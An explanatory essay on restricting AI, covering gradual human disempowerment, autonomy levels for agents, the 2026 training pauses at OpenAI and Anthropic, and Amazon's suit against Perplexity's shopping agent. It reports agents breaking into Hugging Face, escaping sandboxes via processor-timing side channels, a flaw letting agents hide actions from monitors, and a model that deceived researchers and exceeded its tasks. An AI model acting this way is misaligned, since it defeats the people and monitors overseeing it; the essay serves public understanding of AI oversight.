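
1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also need their work, taxes and cooperation.
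3. If machines do the work, the systems no longer need people. Voting and buying then lose force too, because people without wages have little to spend and a state that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to listen to them.
4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, and machines may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more.
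6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The evidence is strongest for the third step. Governments funded by oil revenue hardly need to tax their citizens, and they tend to be less accountable to them. But these governments still need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. A state that used machines for these jobs would remove that check too. No such state exists, so the later steps rest mostly on reasoning.

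Competition may keep people from stopping all this even if they see it happening. A chain that kept a hundred buyers would lose customers to a chain that kept only one. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure from rival states.

This route to a parallel machine society would differ from the one that began on OpenAI's message board. People would hand over their own institutions one task at a time, so no machine would have to break away. Kulveit and colleagues imagine machines eventually drafting and interpreting laws that citizens could not follow without a machine's help.

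*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Restrictions on AI development are meant to interrupt that progress.

### How fast people hand things over

The best-known reply is that all this will take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they divide progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, firms build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage depends on the ones before it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that the gap between models and products is big, since tests of a model do not show whether anyone will find the product useful. Narayanan and Kapoor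 expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They also think AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

Driverless cars fit this account fairly well, because Waymo needs permits and California has taken its cars off the freeways. Moltbook fits it badly because it filled up with agents within days, though few people expect mistakes on a social network to be dangerous. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both of the reply's claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling AI systems without making sure the systems' goals match their own.

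The main disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether people who each control their own agents also control what the agents do together, not about speed, since they also describe a gradual process. In the ambulance example, three dispatchers had working stop buttons, but the hospital still overflowed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while society drifted away from what people want.

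Slow adoption would still help, because it would give people time to notice the drift. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money these systems spend unsupervised. If the supermarket chain had to publish the percentage of orders that a person had read, somebody might object when it fell to 10%, before it reached 1%.

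### Drawing the line at self-written code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. They sort systems into five levels.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
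| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which tools there are |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which actions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it has the request |

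They would rule out only the last level. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the agent writes and runs its own code, which may create security holes that nobody foresaw.

What this rules out is unclear. Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits that condition. Many programmers use agents that write code and run it inside a sandbox. The table would rule out these agents, while the definition would allow them as long as the sandbox holds, though OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes too. The table's version would be much easier to enforce, since the regulator would only have to check whether an agent can run code it has written. But that version would also ban one of the most useful things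 agents do.

The line would also miss most of the machine rules that researchers have found. Neither the pricing programs that learned to avoid a price war nor the agents in the naming game wrote any code. The programs only chose among 15 prices, and the agents only picked letters.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the mistake. The example is powerful, but those computers did not write their own code. It supports requiring a person to confirm certain decisions, however simple the machine is.

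Mitchell and colleagues report finding no clear benefit in full autonomy, though by their analysis agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy because they need less guidance. Supporters of full autonomy also argue that it could teach us about human intelligence and make up for human errors. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a machine with general human-level intelligence should leave people some control.

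### The restrictions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves to restrict their models in 2026, although the EU's AI Office has been able to order corrections since August. Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

| Restriction | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for some work | Outsiders investigated the attack, but not OpenAI's safeguards |
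| OpenAI's second pause | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed some safeguards but had not verified the repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | A release planned for October | OpenAI released a successor after nearly two months | OpenAI ran the tests itself |
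| Anthropic's pause | Its models had acted on real systems during tests | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic said METR would review the incidents |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. The company also stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each project resume after checking it. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published this account on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so the pause delayed the model by weeks at most.

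The new monitoring system may matter more than the pause. If it detects a likely breach of an important security barrier, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. In July, the agents used their message board for more than two days before they got into Hugging Face. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

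During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet. In one test described by The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents used tiny differences in processor timing to pass information between computers that had no network connection. OpenAI fixed what it found and restarted training without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

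The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that the pause was over. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published findings that described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use. Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed, so giving them access is worth more than another promise to be careful.

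The most striking restriction was OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that the company took the model's behaviour seriously enough to give up a finished product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

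On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates it "critical" for hacking ability. It is also the company's first public model rated "high" for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI said the model's documents follow users' directions more closely, but a model can follow directions about a spreadsheet and still enter systems without permission.

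These ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote for itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the highest levels. OpenAI had good reason to, since most of the document dated from 2023 and the July attack had happened during testing, before any release, but a limit is weak if the company can change it when its models reach it.

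Anthropic's pause followed the same pattern. According to Fortune (2026), the company found that its Mythos 5 model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The essay did not stop any training, but evaluators inside OpenAI would have known on 1 October that the pause had ended.

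### A shop that tried to keep agents out

Restrictions can also apply to places. Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep the agent off its site, according to NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools*. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal law against computer hacking.

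An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The hacking law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Comet shops on Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not broken the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

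In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court decided only whether to keep a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent while the case continued. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* points out that Amazon can still argue its case in the trial court. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. Shops can also try to detect and refuse agents, or close the accounts of customers who use them.

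Detection may be difficult, though. Amazon says that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Moltbook had the opposite problem. It was meant only for agents but could not keep people from posting.

The ruling fits Gervais's view that the law reaches machines through people, because it treats the agent's visit as the user's own. That reasoning works when someone has told the agent to buy a kettle. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that entered a website while pursuing a goal of its own, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them there, so the court's reason for protecting Perplexity would not apply to OpenAI.

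Amazon also had a commercial motive. Perplexity argued that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. If every website had a legal right to exclude agents, some would exclude agents that found customers a better price elsewhere.

California's motor vehicle regulator had an easier task when it barred Waymo from freeways, because Waymo's cars need a state permit and are easy to recognise. Waymo could escape the regulator only by giving up its business in California. Public bodies can probably keep agents out most reliably where they already require a licence to enter.

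### Rivals, copies and broken promises

Kulveit and colleagues propose several restrictions, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in certain fields, and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction blocks, the more people gain by getting around it.

Monitoring is a small example of a precaution that gives rivals an advantage. If it adds 20% to OpenAI's computing cost for running an agent, a rival that skips it can run six agents for what OpenAI spends on five. OpenAI could probably absorb that cost, and it could also stop some of its training for 11 days. Stopping for a year would be much harder. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra just days before the stock-market debut of its rival Anthropic.

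Countries face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies will be those where people have the least influence. They think restrictions can succeed only with international coordination.

Models that anyone can download also make it harder to keep autonomous machines out of use. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. If the best downloadable models are six months behind the best private ones, a dangerous ability that every leading company keeps private will still reach the public after about six months, unless the developers of downloadable models withhold it too.

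A six-month delay could still be useful because it gives people time to make society more resilient to misuse of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to trying to limit who has it. While OpenAI was testing its defences, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that an attacker could have used to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. If a downloadable model later finds the same flaw, anyone who has installed the update will be safe from it.

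Promises between companies are easily broken when nobody can enforce them. Amazon says that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later switched the feature back on. A promise to pause training would be harder to police, because a shop can look for agents on its own website, but an outsider can't see what a company is training. Voluntary schemes also don't bind companies that stay out of them, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

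Restrictions also harm people who had no say in them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought barring Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could help a blind person on busy stairs, and robots that defuse bombs. Few of these uses obviously require an agent that writes its own code without limits, so a ban on only that kind of agent might sacrifice very few benefits. Banning all agents would sacrifice many more, and people would have a strong reason to ignore the ban.

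The freeway ban is narrow because Waymo's passengers in California can still get a driverless taxi, though some journeys take longer. Waymo has to satisfy the regulator before the ban ends, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart training.
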